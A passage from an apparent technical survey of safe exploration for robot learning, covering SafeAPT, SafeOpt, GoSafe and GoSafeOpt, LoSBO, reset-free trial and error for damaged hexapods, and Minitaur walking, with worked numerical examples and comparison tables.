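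Kim made the opposite choice for a damaged six-legged robot in simulation, subtracting only 0.5 standard deviations from the predicted survival on the first trial and 0.35 on later ones. If the prediction errors were normal, a gait that only just passed would actually fall below the cut-off 31 per cent of the time on the first trial and 36 per cent on later ones. Even this mild caution seems to have helped, since it was what most clearly improved the gaits when Kim compared different versions.

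A robot that never stops learning faces a harder problem, because no fixed κ is large enough. At 2.3 per cent per trial, the union bound passes 100 per cent at the 44th trial and then says nothing. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, deal with the same problem for controllers that engineers update again and again. They fix a total risk α for the system's whole life and release it in shrinking portions, starting with

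α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20, …

The portion for step k, counting from zero, is α / ((k + 1)(k + 2)), and the portions sum to α over infinitely many steps.

If SafeAPT used this schedule with a total of 5 per cent, κ would start at 1.96, reach 3.5 by the 15th trial and 5.1 by the 600th. An equal split needs a κ of only 3.8 throughout, so the shrinking schedule is worth using only when the number of trials is unknown. However, its κ is largest in the later trials, when the model has more data and its standard deviations are smaller.

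Tangri and Calliess also avoid relying on an accurate simulator. They judge a new controller from data that an older, safe controller collected, giving more weight to the runs in which the old controller acted as the new one would. The new controller acts only after it passes this test. They suggest that methods such as SafeAPT could propose the controllers to be tested.

This would be difficult with a diverse archive, because the test needs more data when the new controller's actions differ more from the old one's, and a QD archive consists of deliberately different behaviours. In their experiments, the method had a budget of 10 million steps on two benchmark tasks and one million on a third, and they say its main limitation is its need for data. Their definition of safety is also looser in that it limits a controller's average cost, so a controller that passes can still have bad individual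 trials.

### When the model is wrong

The SafeAPT figures above all depend on the accuracy of the Gaussian process. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested this accuracy under rather favourable conditions. They generated 100 smooth random functions, drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each, and fitted a Gaussian process with the right kernel and length scale to each set. They then checked whether the true function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere.

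On average, it left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the rate varied widely from one function to another. This variation is more worrying than the average because a designer has one robot with one safety function, and a model that is accurate over many possible robots may be wrong about that one nearly every time.

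They also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, each time from a safe starting point and with the factor fixed at 2. It tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs, or about 29 per cent. If each trial had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe, as the normal distribution implies, about 29 per cent of 15-trial runs would include an unsafe setting. So the result does not prove that the risk per trial was higher than 2.3 per cent, but it does show that a factor of 2 gives little protection over a whole run.

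When they replaced the fixed factor with one derived from theory, none of the 10,000 runs had a violation. Calculating that factor requires an upper limit on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, which measures roughly how strongly a function can vary under the chosen kernel. When they set this limit too low, 1,338 runs had violations. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers currently have no way to derive such a limit from what they usually know about a machine.

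SafeAPT has an advantage over these tests because its model starts from simulated safety values instead of a constant. But the Gaussian process then has to model the simulator's error, which may not be smooth. A stroke that just misses an obstacle in simulation and a slightly longer one that hits it can have similar descriptors but quite different safety scores on the real table.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

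Kaushik and colleagues compared SafeAPT with several other methods in simulation and on a real robot. They report that SafeAPT found high-performing behaviours within a few minutes of real operation while keeping safety violations to a minimum. Both results matter, because a robot could avoid safety violations by hardly moving.

The worst-case archive and the learned safety model compensate for each other's weaknesses. Without the safety model, the robot's safety measurements could not influence its later choices. With only one simulated condition, the archive could fill up with behaviours that are safe only under that condition, and the safety model would probably start from overly optimistic values.

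Physical trials are so few that even a record without violations would leave room for doubt. Suppose a robot completed 120 independent trials without a violation. If each trial had the full 2.3 per cent risk that κ = 2 allows, the chance of this result would be 6 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the result would rule out only violation rates above about 2.5 per cent per trial. At that rate, a search of 600 trials would average 15 violations.

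### Restored starts and a fixed archive

The trials in SafeAPT are episodic, meaning the set-up returns to the same starting state before each one. In the hockey example, someone or something would have to put the puck back. Because of these resets, a safety score depends only on the behaviour, and the model can carry it over from one trial to the next. Without them, the safety model would also need the starting state as an input, and more data to cover it.

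The robot also adds no behaviours to the archive, which is generated entirely in simulation. Its trials determine which stored behaviours are safe and useful, so coverage can only shrink on the hardware as the filter removes entries.

A QD search on the physical robot would keep producing new behaviours by mutation. Each one would need a run in every simulated condition to give the safety model a starting value. Without those runs, the model could only estimate the behaviour's safety from its similarity to behaviours already tried.

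## SafeOpt and GoSafe: growing a safe set from a known start

SafeOpt relies entirely on this kind of similarity. Sui and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2015 for problems where even one unsafe trial is unacceptable. It needs no simulator, but it does need at least one controller known to be safe, however poorly it performs, and it searches outwards from there. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig adapted SafeOpt to robots in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). The original algorithm treated a setting as safe if it performed well enough. Their version allows separate safety limits, because a controller can track its target closely and still be unsafe in other ways.

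### How the safe set grows

Let a be the controller's parameters and g(a) a safety score that a trial measures, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, shifted so that zero or more means safe. A Gaussian process turns the trials so far into a lower bound l(a) and an upper bound u(a), a set number of standard deviations either side of the prediction. The rule also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast safety can change: the scores of two controllers a distance d apart differ by at most L × d. The new safe set is

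Sₙ = { a′ : l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 for some a in Sₙ₋₁ }

With several safety limits, a controller has to pass this test for each of them.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers only maximisers and expanders. A maximiser is a controller whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound so far. An expander is a controller that would let SafeOpt certify at least one new controller as safe if its measured safety were as high as its upper bound, u(a). SafeOpt runs the maximiser or expander with the widest gap between its bounds. Early on, it usually tries controllers at the edge of the safe set, where the model is least certain.

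Berkenkamp and colleagues prove two results that hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. Every controller tried in the whole run is safe, and after a finite number of trials the algorithm's best guess is within a chosen tolerance of the best controller it could safely reach. The proof assumes that:

- the starting controllers really are safe, and the candidates form a finite list;
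- L is correct;
- extreme measurement errors are no more common than under a normal distribution;
- the performance and safety functions have a reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm of at most B, a number the designer knows.

The bounds must then lie this many standard deviations from the prediction:

B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σ is the scale of the noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about the functions. This guarantee is stronger than SafeAPT's bound, which covers one trial at a time, but it requires a wide margin, more than 10 standard deviations if B is 10. In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 standard deviations, which they say roughly corresponds to limiting the risk per trial. They also left out L and relied on the Gaussian process's lower bound alone, so in practice their protection was much like that of SafeAPT's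 filter.

### A safe set that meets a gap

In this invented example, a gait has one parameter, its step frequency, which ranges from 0.6 to 4 Hz. The safety score is the number of degrees by which the trunk stays under its tilt limit. The robot is steady below 2.0 Hz and above 2.6 Hz, but in between, its trunk rocks in time with its steps and tilts too far. The designer knows that 1.0 Hz is safe and that the score changes by at most 20 degrees per hertz. Each trial measures the score to within 1 degree.

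| Trial at | Measured margin | Lower bound | Safe set then reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | 10.0° | 9.0° | 1.45 Hz |
| 1.45 Hz | 5.5° | 4.5° | 1.68 Hz |
| 1.68 Hz | 3.3° | 2.3° | 1.79 Hz |
| 1.79 Hz | 2.1° | 1.1° | 1.84 Hz |

Each trial halves the remaining distance to 1.9 Hz, where the margin is no larger than the measurement error. The safe set never gets past that point. Certifying 2.6 Hz from there would require a lower bound of 14 degrees on the margin, but the true margin is 1 degree. No other safe frequency below the gap would work either, because a bound high enough to certify a frequency above the gap would also certify every frequency in between, including the unsafe ones, which cannot happen if L and the bounds are correct.

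The version without L usually has the same limit, because its predictions far from any trial are too uncertain to certify any behaviour as safe. SafeAPT can accept behaviours on both sides of a gap, but only because its simulator supplies starting values for both.

### Families of behaviour out of reach

An engineer who wants one good gait may lose little by staying below 1.9 Hz, but in a QD search the gap can leave a whole group of cells empty. If the descriptor is the robot's final position and only fast gaits reach the outer cells, those cells stay empty however many trials the robot runs. The inner cells can still fill, because the gap is in the space of controllers and a slow gait may end in the same place as a fast one.

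The designer could start with several safe controllers, one from each known family of gaits, but this would not help with families that nobody has found yet.

SafeOpt's choice of trials also works against variety. A gait that is slow overall but the best in its cell is not a maximiser, so SafeOpt tests it only if it might enlarge the safe set. A QD version would have to compare each candidate with the elite of the cell it is likely to land in.

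SafeOpt also scales poorly with the number of parameters because it checks a finite list of candidates, usually a grid. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes this as impractical for more than three parameters. A grid with ten values for each of the 36 parameters of a six-legged gait would have 10³⁶ points.

### Interrupting a trial

SafeOpt selects each trial in advance and lets it run to the end. But Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that a robot's computer can monitor the trial and intervene. The robot can then try a controller not known to be safe if a safe one can take over in time. The safe controller has to act before the robot leaves the safe region, whereas a recovery policy brings the robot back after it has left.

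GoSafe first runs ordinary SafeOpt from a fixed starting state. When that yields nothing more, it runs safe controllers from other starting states to learn where each of them works as a backup. It then tries controllers outside the safe set. If the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work, the backup takes over. If the trial is not interrupted, the new controller joins the safe set and SafeOpt expands from there. An interruption does not prove that the controller would have failed, so GoSafe may retry it once the backups cover more states.

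Learning the backups this way means searching over states and parameters together, which is feasible only for very simple machines. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, avoid that search by using the states that safe trials pass through anyway. If a controller keeps the robot safe for a whole trial, it would also keep it safe from any state along the way, so the algorithm stores each of those states with that controller as its backup. A trial of an unknown controller may continue from state x only while some stored backup a* with state x* satisfies

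l(a*) ≥ Lₓ(‖x − x*‖ + Ξ)

where Lₓ limits how fast safety changes with the state, and Ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement.

In the example, let the trunk's tilt stand for the whole state, and let the backup be the 1.0 Hz gait, with its lower bound of 9 degrees. If Lₓ is 1.5 and Ξ is 1 degree, a trial may continue while the tilt is within 9/1.5 − 1 = 5 degrees of a tilt recorded at 1.0 Hz. Suppose the robot tries 2.3 Hz, and its tilt is 4.8 degrees from the nearest recorded tilt at one measurement and 5.6 degrees at the next. The backup then takes over with a guaranteed margin of 9 − 1.5 × 5.6 = 0.6 degrees. If the robot instead tries 3.0 Hz and its trunk stays steady, that gait joins the safe set. With a measured margin of 8 degrees, the safe set then also covers 2.65 to 3.35 Hz, on the far side of the gap.

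### What the backup has to assume

Like SafeOpt's guarantee, GoSafeOpt's holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, but it needs further assumptions. The measured state must include everything that affects what happens next. On a walking robot, that would include which feet are on the ground. The designer also has to know Ξ, which Sukhija and colleagues admit can be hard to estimate.

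Safety must depend only on the worst moment of a trial, as it does when a robot has to stay a minimum distance from a wall. Limits on accumulated quantities, such as motor wear, do not meet this requirement, because the amounts accumulated before and after the switch can each be within the limit but exceed it together.

Even with all these assumptions, GoSafe cannot find some safe controllers. Baumann and colleagues guarantee finding the best one only if its whole path stays among states from which a backup can be learned. A hopping robot leaves the ground and enters states that no walking gait has visited, so the monitor would probably stop the hop at take-off even if the landing would have been safe. GoSafe can therefore cross a gap between controllers only if the new behaviour passes through familiar states. This limits variety, because the most novel behaviours are the most likely to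 be stopped early.

Both methods also start each trial from a known state. Sukhija and colleagues describe an extension to varying start states, but the initial controllers must then be safe when a trial begins in any of those states.

### Trials on a quadrotor, a pendulum and an arm

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version of SafeOpt on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm tuned two controller settings for a one-metre move, and each trial lasted five seconds. In 30 trials it tried no unsafe settings, although the permitted range included some that were certain to cause a crash. The trials ran without human help, which is easier with a robot that can fly back to its starting point.

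For a second controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues at first defined safety by tracking error alone. Aggressive settings tracked well but amplified the sensor noise, and the search ended in a serious crash. When they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the robot could tilt, the search stayed within the limits. The guarantee covers only what the safety score measures, and the first score did not measure how fast the robot tilted.

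Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging the horizontal arm it is attached to. GoSafe tuned two controller settings. It spent 20 trials on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 on learning where the backups worked, then began to try uncertified controllers. The backup cut most of these trials short, but the search eventually found a second safe area with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped in several full runs. A form of constrained expected improvement, the kind of rule used for the simulated iCub, found a similar controller in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but failed 10 and 7 times. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed many more trials.

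The largest of these tests used a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints, which had to follow a path close to a wall. Sukhija and colleagues tuned three stiffness settings in three runs of 50 trials each. GoSafeOpt never violated the limit, and the backup steered the arm away from the wall when a trial brought it too close. A version of SafeOpt for larger parameter spaces was equally safe but found worse controllers. However, Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task has separate safe regions, so it does not clearly test whether GoSafeOpt can cross a gap between them. A simulated task in which the arm had to reach a target had such regions, and only GoSafeOpt reached the second one. On average, 99.9 per cent of its trials in that task were safe, compared with 100 per cent for SafeOpt.

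By the same calculation as for SafeAPT, the 150 trials on the real arm rule out only violation rates above about 2 per cent. Before these trials, Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the algorithm's constants, then refined them in controlled experiments on the arm.

### Smoothness constants that nobody knows

The guarantee depends on B and L being correct. Because B was unknown, earlier robot experiments used fixed margins of 2 to 4 standard deviations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests different margins on 100 artificial functions whose true norm is 10, with 10,000 runs on each. The 29 per cent violation rate reported above for a fixed margin of 2 came from the worst of these functions, and the average across all 100 was about 4 per cent.

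| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, margin fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | none | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | none | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | none | 90.9% |

Final performance is how far the controller chosen at the end had improved from the safety limit towards the true best. A cautiously high guess for B can prevent a run from starting at all. This happened in two thirds of runs with B set to double the correct value, and in almost a third even with the correct value.

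LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is the remedy proposed in the same paper. It removes the Gaussian process from the safety rule. If a trial at x measures y, the measurement error is at most E, and the safety limit is h, the algorithm certifies every x′ for which

y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h

This holds because the true value at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L‖x − x′‖ between x and x′. The result is certain, with no failure probability δ, as long as L and E are correct. The Gaussian process still chooses among the certified settings, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. The table of step frequencies above uses the same arithmetic, with E = 1 degree and h = 0.

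L is easier to interpret than B, since an engineer may have some idea of how sensitive a machine is to a setting. But setting L too low is still dangerous. If the designer in the example had assumed 5 degrees per hertz instead of 20, the first trial would have certified everything up to 2.8 Hz as safe, including the whole unsafe gap. Setting L too high slows the search. At 100 degrees per hertz, the safe set would have needed 21 trials instead of 4 to get within 0.1 Hz of its limit. The robot cannot safely estimate L first, because the trials used to estimate it would already have to be safe.

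The tests of LoSBO used an L calculated from the true function and increased by 10 per cent, a value no engineer would have. LoSBO has no proof that it will explore everything it could safely reach, and it cannot cross a gap. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, can handle more parameters because it searches the certified regions directly instead of checking a grid.

### Successors

Other researchers have kept B and tried to learn it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a Bayesian optimisation algorithm that estimates the norm from data, with statistical guarantees for the estimate and a proof that the algorithm is safe. This improves on earlier estimates that lacked guarantees. But a function can be smooth wherever the robot has been and steep elsewhere, so any such estimate depends on an assumption about the untested region. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation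 via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the norm from samples, and one of its demonstrations uses 50 data points, as many as a whole run on the Panda arm.

Two newer methods drop the fixed starting state by learning a dynamics model. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), each exploratory move must stay safe and end in a known safe set under every dynamics model that still fits the data. The next move starts there, so no reset is necessary. Exploration stops when the machine can no longer safely reach any state and action where the model is still too uncertain.

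*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) plans moves through the states where its model is least certain, subject to the safety limits. Its guarantee holds with or without resets. Both methods seek unfamiliar states, as a QD search seeks unfamiliar behaviours, but they produce a dynamics model instead of an archive.

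## Reset-free trial and error on a damaged hexapod

A robot that loses a leg while searching a collapsed building has to recover where it stands, because nobody is there to carry it back to a starting point after each trial. Intelligent Trial and Error requires the robot to return to that point, but *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) removes this requirement. With its algorithm, Reset-free Trial and Error, the damaged robot keeps walking towards its target. Every few seconds of walking count as a trial, and the next trial starts wherever the last one ended.

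### An archive of displacements

MAP-Elites builds the archive in a simulation of the intact robot, as it does for Intelligent Trial and Error, but the descriptor is where the robot ends up. The archive holds hundreds of short behaviours that end in different places, such as 30 cm ahead, 20 cm back or off to one side, whereas the older archive holds many ways of walking forward. MAP-Elites keeps only the best behaviour found for each place. In later experiments with the same kind of robot, each behaviour lasted three seconds and followed a fixed pattern of leg movements without reacting to sensors.

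Damage changes where these behaviours take the robot. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019) gives the example of a gait that should move the robot forward but turns it right because of a damaged leg. Once the robot has learned the gait's new effect, the gait is still a good way to turn right.

The algorithm learns with the same formula as Intelligent Trial and Error, but uses displacement instead of speed. One Gaussian process predicts forward displacement and another predicts sideways displacement. Both take the displacement that the archive lists for a behaviour as their input and as the starting point for their predictions. If one forward gait veers right, the prediction for every gait with a similar archive displacement also shifts right.

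The algorithm chooses each behaviour with Monte Carlo tree search, simulating many short journeys from the robot's current position. In each journey, it picks a behaviour, draws an outcome from the model's uncertain prediction, moves the simulated robot there, and repeats. Reaching the target earns a reward, and hitting an obstacle incurs a penalty. As the search continues, it samples the first behaviours with the best average results more often. The robot then carries out only the first behaviour of the best plan, measures where it ended up, and plans again.

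### One decision beside a wall

The numbers in this example are invented. A hexapod has lost its right middle leg. Its target is 60 cm straight ahead, and a wall on its right runs parallel to its path. The robot's body touches the wall if its centre moves more than 5 cm to the right.

Before any trial, the model gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 10 cm. The correlation between the errors of two behaviours is exp(−D²/L²), where D is the distance between their archive displacements and L is 30 cm. In the robot's only trial so far, in open space, a gait that the archive lists as 30 cm straight ahead took it 20 cm ahead and 8 cm to the right. The example leaves out measurement noise and changes of heading, and checks for collisions only at the end of each move.

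| Behaviour | In the archive | Predicted now | Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 30 cm ahead | 20 cm ahead, 8 cm right | 0 | certain |
| Slight left | 30 cm ahead, 10 cm left | 21 cm ahead, 3 cm left | 4.5 cm | 4.0% |
| Sharp left | 20 cm ahead, 20 cm left | 14 cm ahead, 15 cm left | 8.2 cm | 0.6% |

Without learning, the robot would choose the straight gait and walk into the wall. With learning, its choice depends on the collision penalty. Suppose the score is the expected progress towards the target in centimetres, minus the penalty times the chance of a collision. With a penalty of 100, slight left scores 17 and sharp left 11, so the robot goes slightly left. With a penalty of 500, the scores fall to 1 and 9, and it goes sharply left. A real tree search would also count what each move makes possible afterwards.

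Suppose the penalty is 100, and the slight-left gait moves the robot 22 cm forward and 1 cm to the right. That is about 4 cm further right than predicted, well within one standard deviation. The model now has two measurements, and both show a drift to the right. Its prediction for the sharp-left gait changes from 15 cm left to 10 cm left, and the standard deviation falls from 8.2 to 5.1 cm. The robot is now 38 cm from the target and 4 cm from touching the wall, and it makes its next decision from there.

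### Learning on the way to the target

The robot can learn during its task because it learns where each behaviour takes it instead of how well the behaviour scores. *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and Mouret, 2016) introduced this idea. In Intelligent Trial and Error, the model predicts performance on one task, so a new task needs new measurements. But if the robot learns that a gait moves it 20 cm ahead and 8 cm right, it can use simple geometry to calculate the gait's value for a target in any direction. It can therefore change targets after every step without losing what it has learned.

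The first test of reset-free trial and error used a simulated point that moves in steps of length 0.1, with simulated damage that rotated half of the possible directions by 0.5 radians. The point had to travel from the origin to (2, 2). By learning on the way, it arrived in almost as few steps as if it had known about the damage from the start. The usual alternative, learning to move in four directions before setting off, took many more steps. A simulated hexapod without its right middle leg also needed fewer steps when it learned on the way.

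Displacement is measured relative to the robot, so a trial in one corner of the room can inform a decision in another. This works only if a behaviour has the same effect wherever and however it starts. To make that assumption more plausible, Kaushik and colleagues return the robot's joints to a fixed posture between behaviours. The robot can do this small reset alone, and it removes much of the variation in starting posture that makes fragile gaits unreliable. The reset doesn't help when the floor changes or when a leg is already pressed against a wall. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that robot arms are an exception to the assumption, since what an arm's hand can do depends on where it already is.

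Adapting during a task can also make a robot perform worse for a while, because it tries some bad gaits as it travels. Kim measured this on simulated six-legged robots with a score that averages walking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the trials and the final gait. When the joints of one leg locked, the default gait still worked fairly well. Adaptation found a gait that was 0.098 better, but the average score was 0.035 lower than without adaptation. The drop was inconclusive, but it suggests that a mildly damaged robot with a short distance left may do just as well to keep its default gait.

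### Results with missing and shortened legs

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated wheeled robot, a simulated hexapod and a real hexapod. The robots had to reach a sequence of targets in an arena with obstacles. The damage included missing or shortened legs and faulty motors. The baselines included the same planner without learning and TEXPLORE, a reinforcement learning method that also learns a model while it acts.

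The robots recovered most of their ability to get around without human help. According to Kaushik and colleagues, a hexapod with one blocked leg recovered 77.5 per cent of the intact robot's capability. The planner without learning got stuck in an obstacle, as the straight gait would have done in the example. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues do not report collision counts for any of the methods, so the experiments show that learning helped the robot reach its destination but not how safely it travelled.

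In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test by removing the right middle leg of a real hexapod and sending the robot through a walled maze. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, and the planner had the locations of the walls. They ran each method 16 times, four times with each of four archives.

With Reset-free Trial and Error, the real robot needed a median of 53 behaviours to get through the maze. In simulation, where either one leg was blocked in the air or both middle legs were damaged, the median was 28. The real robot's missing right leg made it hard to turn left, and the archive did not contain enough alternatives. The median also depended heavily on which of the four archives the robot used. It was 28 with one and above 50 with each of the others, although the same procedure produced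 all four. Allard and colleagues attribute this to luck, since some archives happen to contain many gaits that hardly use the missing leg.

Their own method, Hierarchical Trial and Error, keeps the planner but depends less on luck. It builds each three-second movement from three one-second movements and stores different ways of doing each shorter one, varying how much each leg touches the ground. The robot can then replace a movement that relies on the missing leg with one that ends in the same place but uses other legs. The median number of behaviours on the real robot fell to 26.

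Adding the six leg contacts to the descriptor of an ordinary archive helped less. The median was 46 behaviours, and planning over the much larger archive made each run several times as long. An archive for damage recovery thus benefits from variety both in where the robot can go and in how it gets there, but giving every combination its own cell slows planning.

### Collisions in the first trials

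Planning around obstacles lowers the risk of a collision only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. As with SafeAPT, the first trial depends entirely on the simulated values and the initial standard deviation, and here the simulated robot was intact. If the hexapod in the example had lost its leg right beside the wall, the model would have predicted that the straight gait would end 30 cm ahead, clear of the wall.

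Only the standard deviation could have shown the planner that the move was risky. With the 10 cm assumed in the example, the estimated chance of hitting the wall is 31 per cent. Kaushik and colleagues set the corresponding value by hand to 0.03, because a few data points are not enough to tune it reliably. If the unit is metres, that is 3 cm, and the estimated chance drops to 5 per cent, even though the move does end in the wall. A designer who has never seen the damage has little basis for choosing between the two values.

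In those first trials, free space protects the robot better than the model does. If no behaviour can carry the robot more than 40 cm, a robot with more than 40 cm of clear floor on every side cannot hit anything on its first trial, however wrong the archive's predictions are. A robot that is damaged 10 cm from a wall could hit it on the first trial.

Later trials are safer, but the simulator's error may not vary smoothly across the archive. Two behaviours in the archive with endpoints 10 cm apart may use the legs quite differently, so measuring one can lead to a confident but wrong prediction for the other. SafeAPT has the same problem.

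The search also estimates risk from a limited number of simulated journeys. Allard and colleagues allowed 3,200 per decision, divided among all the behaviours considered. If a behaviour with a 4 per cent chance of a collision is simulated 25 times, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the simulations includes a collision. Even with a perfect estimate, the planner would trade risk against progress, as constrained expected improvement does.

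The model predicts where a behaviour ends but not how far the body tilts on the way, so the calculation does not account for falls. In the simulated maze, robots occasionally flipped onto their backs or got stuck in a corner, and Allard and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it was unfinished after 80 behaviours. Hierarchical Trial and Error had 78 per cent fewer such failures than Reset-free Trial and Error.

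Even in reset-free trial and error, a robot that ends up on its back needs a reset. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) adapted a four-legged robot to walking in human shoes. Their software kept steering it towards points inside a marked workspace, so nobody had to carry it back, but an operator still had to set it upright after a fall.

Kaushik and colleagues tried to improve the first predictions by giving the robot more than one archive. Their algorithm, APROL, used 57 archives for the hexapod, each from a simulation with a different combination of leg damage and floor friction. It favours archives whose predictions have matched the robot's movements so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. In simulation, APROL reached the target in fewer steps than Reset-free Trial and Error, even though none of its archives exactly matched the actual situation. With APROL,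 a real hexapod with a blocked leg walked around a wooden box to its goal in all eight runs.

Allard and colleagues did not see the same advantage. In their simulated maze, APROL needed a median of 39 behaviours, compared with 28 for Reset-free Trial and Error, though APROL failed outright less often. They had given APROL only 21 archives and a different planner. APROL chooses its first archive without any measurements to guide it, so the first trial remains the riskiest.

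### Reset-free adaptation and reset-free discovery

The algorithm is reset-free only after deployment. Lim and colleagues point out that its archive is built entirely in simulation, with a reset before every evaluation. Building a hexapod archive typically takes one to two days on a computer cluster, according to the software's documentation (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2017, *Code for the Reset-free Trial and Error learning paper (RTE) experiments*).

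Kaushik and colleagues used 500,000 simulated evaluations to build each hexapod archive, whereas the robot executed only 53 behaviours in the real maze, which took less than three minutes of walking.

As with SafeAPT, the robot adds no behaviours to the archive while it adapts. If several gaits produce the same movement after the damage, the robot has fewer distinct moves and may have trouble reaching some places, as it had trouble turning left in the maze.

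Reset-free discovery means building the archive on a robot that tries new gaits from wherever it is, without being reset. Reset-free Trial and Error cannot do this because its model needs the displacement listed in the archive for each gait, and a newly mutated gait has none.

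## Learning to walk in a bounded workspace

Reinforcement learning on physical robots has the same problem. A computer tries actions and adjusts a controller, called a policy, to earn more of a numerical reward. An untrained policy has no list of displacements to plan with, so a legged robot learning from scratch soon falls over or walks out of its workspace, and someone has to put it back. To avoid these manual resets, researchers have used the robot's other skills to bring it back, had a reliable controller take over before a fall, or automated the reset with extra machinery and software.

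### Directions that undo each other

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs 7 kg and is 60 cm long. It learned entirely on the real floor, without any simulation. Each walking direction is a separate task with its own policy, and the reward for one control step is

r = w₁Δx + w₂Δy + w₃Δθ − 0.001|a|²

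Here Δx and Δy are the distances moved forwards and sideways, relative to the robot's heading at the start of the episode. Δθ is the change in heading, and the last term penalises abrupt motor commands. The weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) are (1, 0, 0) for walking forwards, (−1, 0, 0) for walking backwards and (0, 0, 0.5) for turning left.

Before each episode, a scheduler determines the direction of the workspace's centre relative to the robot and picks the task that leads there. With two tasks, the robot practises walking forwards if the centre is in front of it and backwards if the centre is behind it. Alternating the tasks would not work, because one policy may learn faster and carry the robot farther out than the other can bring it back.

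The scheduler relies on every task having an opposite and on a half-trained policy moving the robot at least slightly the right way most of the time. Ha and colleagues found that the robot usually needed 10 to 20 episodes before it moved even 1 cm in the desired direction. Until then it was unlikely to get far from the centre.

With only two tasks, the steering is rough, because the centre can be up to 90 degrees off the robot's line of travel. If the robot is a distance R from the centre and walks a distance d in a straight line, it ends up closer to the centre only if

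cos φ > d / 2R

where φ is the angle between its path and the direction of the centre. From 2 m out, a walk of 1 m helps if φ is below about 75 degrees, but a walk of 3 m helps only below 41 degrees. The scheduler therefore becomes less dependable as the robot learns to walk farther. To deal with long walks, the system ends an episode early if the robot is near the boundary and still heading towards it.

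### A tilt limit with an adjustable penalty

To reduce falls, Ha and colleagues limited how far the trunk may tilt, to 15 degrees forwards or backwards (pitch) and 30 degrees sideways (roll). The safety margin at each step is

f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

and the policy has to keep its expected value at zero or above. The algorithm enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that changes during learning. It maximises the sum of r + λf, raising λ when the average margin is negative and lowering it when the margin is positive.

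Suppose, for example, that a fast gait earns 1.0 per step with an average margin of −4 degrees, and a steady gait earns 0.7 with a margin of +3 degrees. When λ is zero, the fast gait scores higher. While the robot uses it, its negative margin raises λ. At λ = 0.05, the fast gait scores 0.80 and the steady gait 0.85, so the policy shifts to the steady gait.

An average margin can stay positive despite large violations. If the trunk pitches by 10 degrees in three quarters of the steps and by 25 degrees in the rest, with little roll, the average margin is +1.25 degrees. The constraint holds even though the robot exceeds the limit in a quarter of the steps.

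In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times over 150,000 steps with this method, far fewer than without a safety term. A fixed penalty weight of 1.0 reduced this to about 10 falls, but a weight of 100 made the robot walk poorly. Finding a good fixed weight takes many training runs, which is impractical on a real robot.

### Ninety minutes on a flat floor

The Minitaur robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on a flat 5 by 2 m area in about an hour and a half, over 135 episodes, and nobody had to touch it. *Exploring Nature-Inspired Robot Agility* (Peng and Ha, 2020) shows a run without human resets in which the robot was walking steadily after 72 minutes. An earlier system by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues took two hours to learn a single policy and needed roughly a hundred or more manual resets.

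The robot still fell often. In one session, it fell 16 times and flipped over 33 times, more than once for every three episodes. A hand-written stand-up routine righted it all 49 times, helped by a cardboard box under the body that gave the legs room to move. The researchers also hung the robot's cables from a swinging rod overhead to prevent tangling. They estimate that the robot would have left the workspace 40 times without the scheduler. Without the scheduler or the stand-up routine, the session could therefore have needed up to 89 human interventions, and the routine prevented more than half of them.

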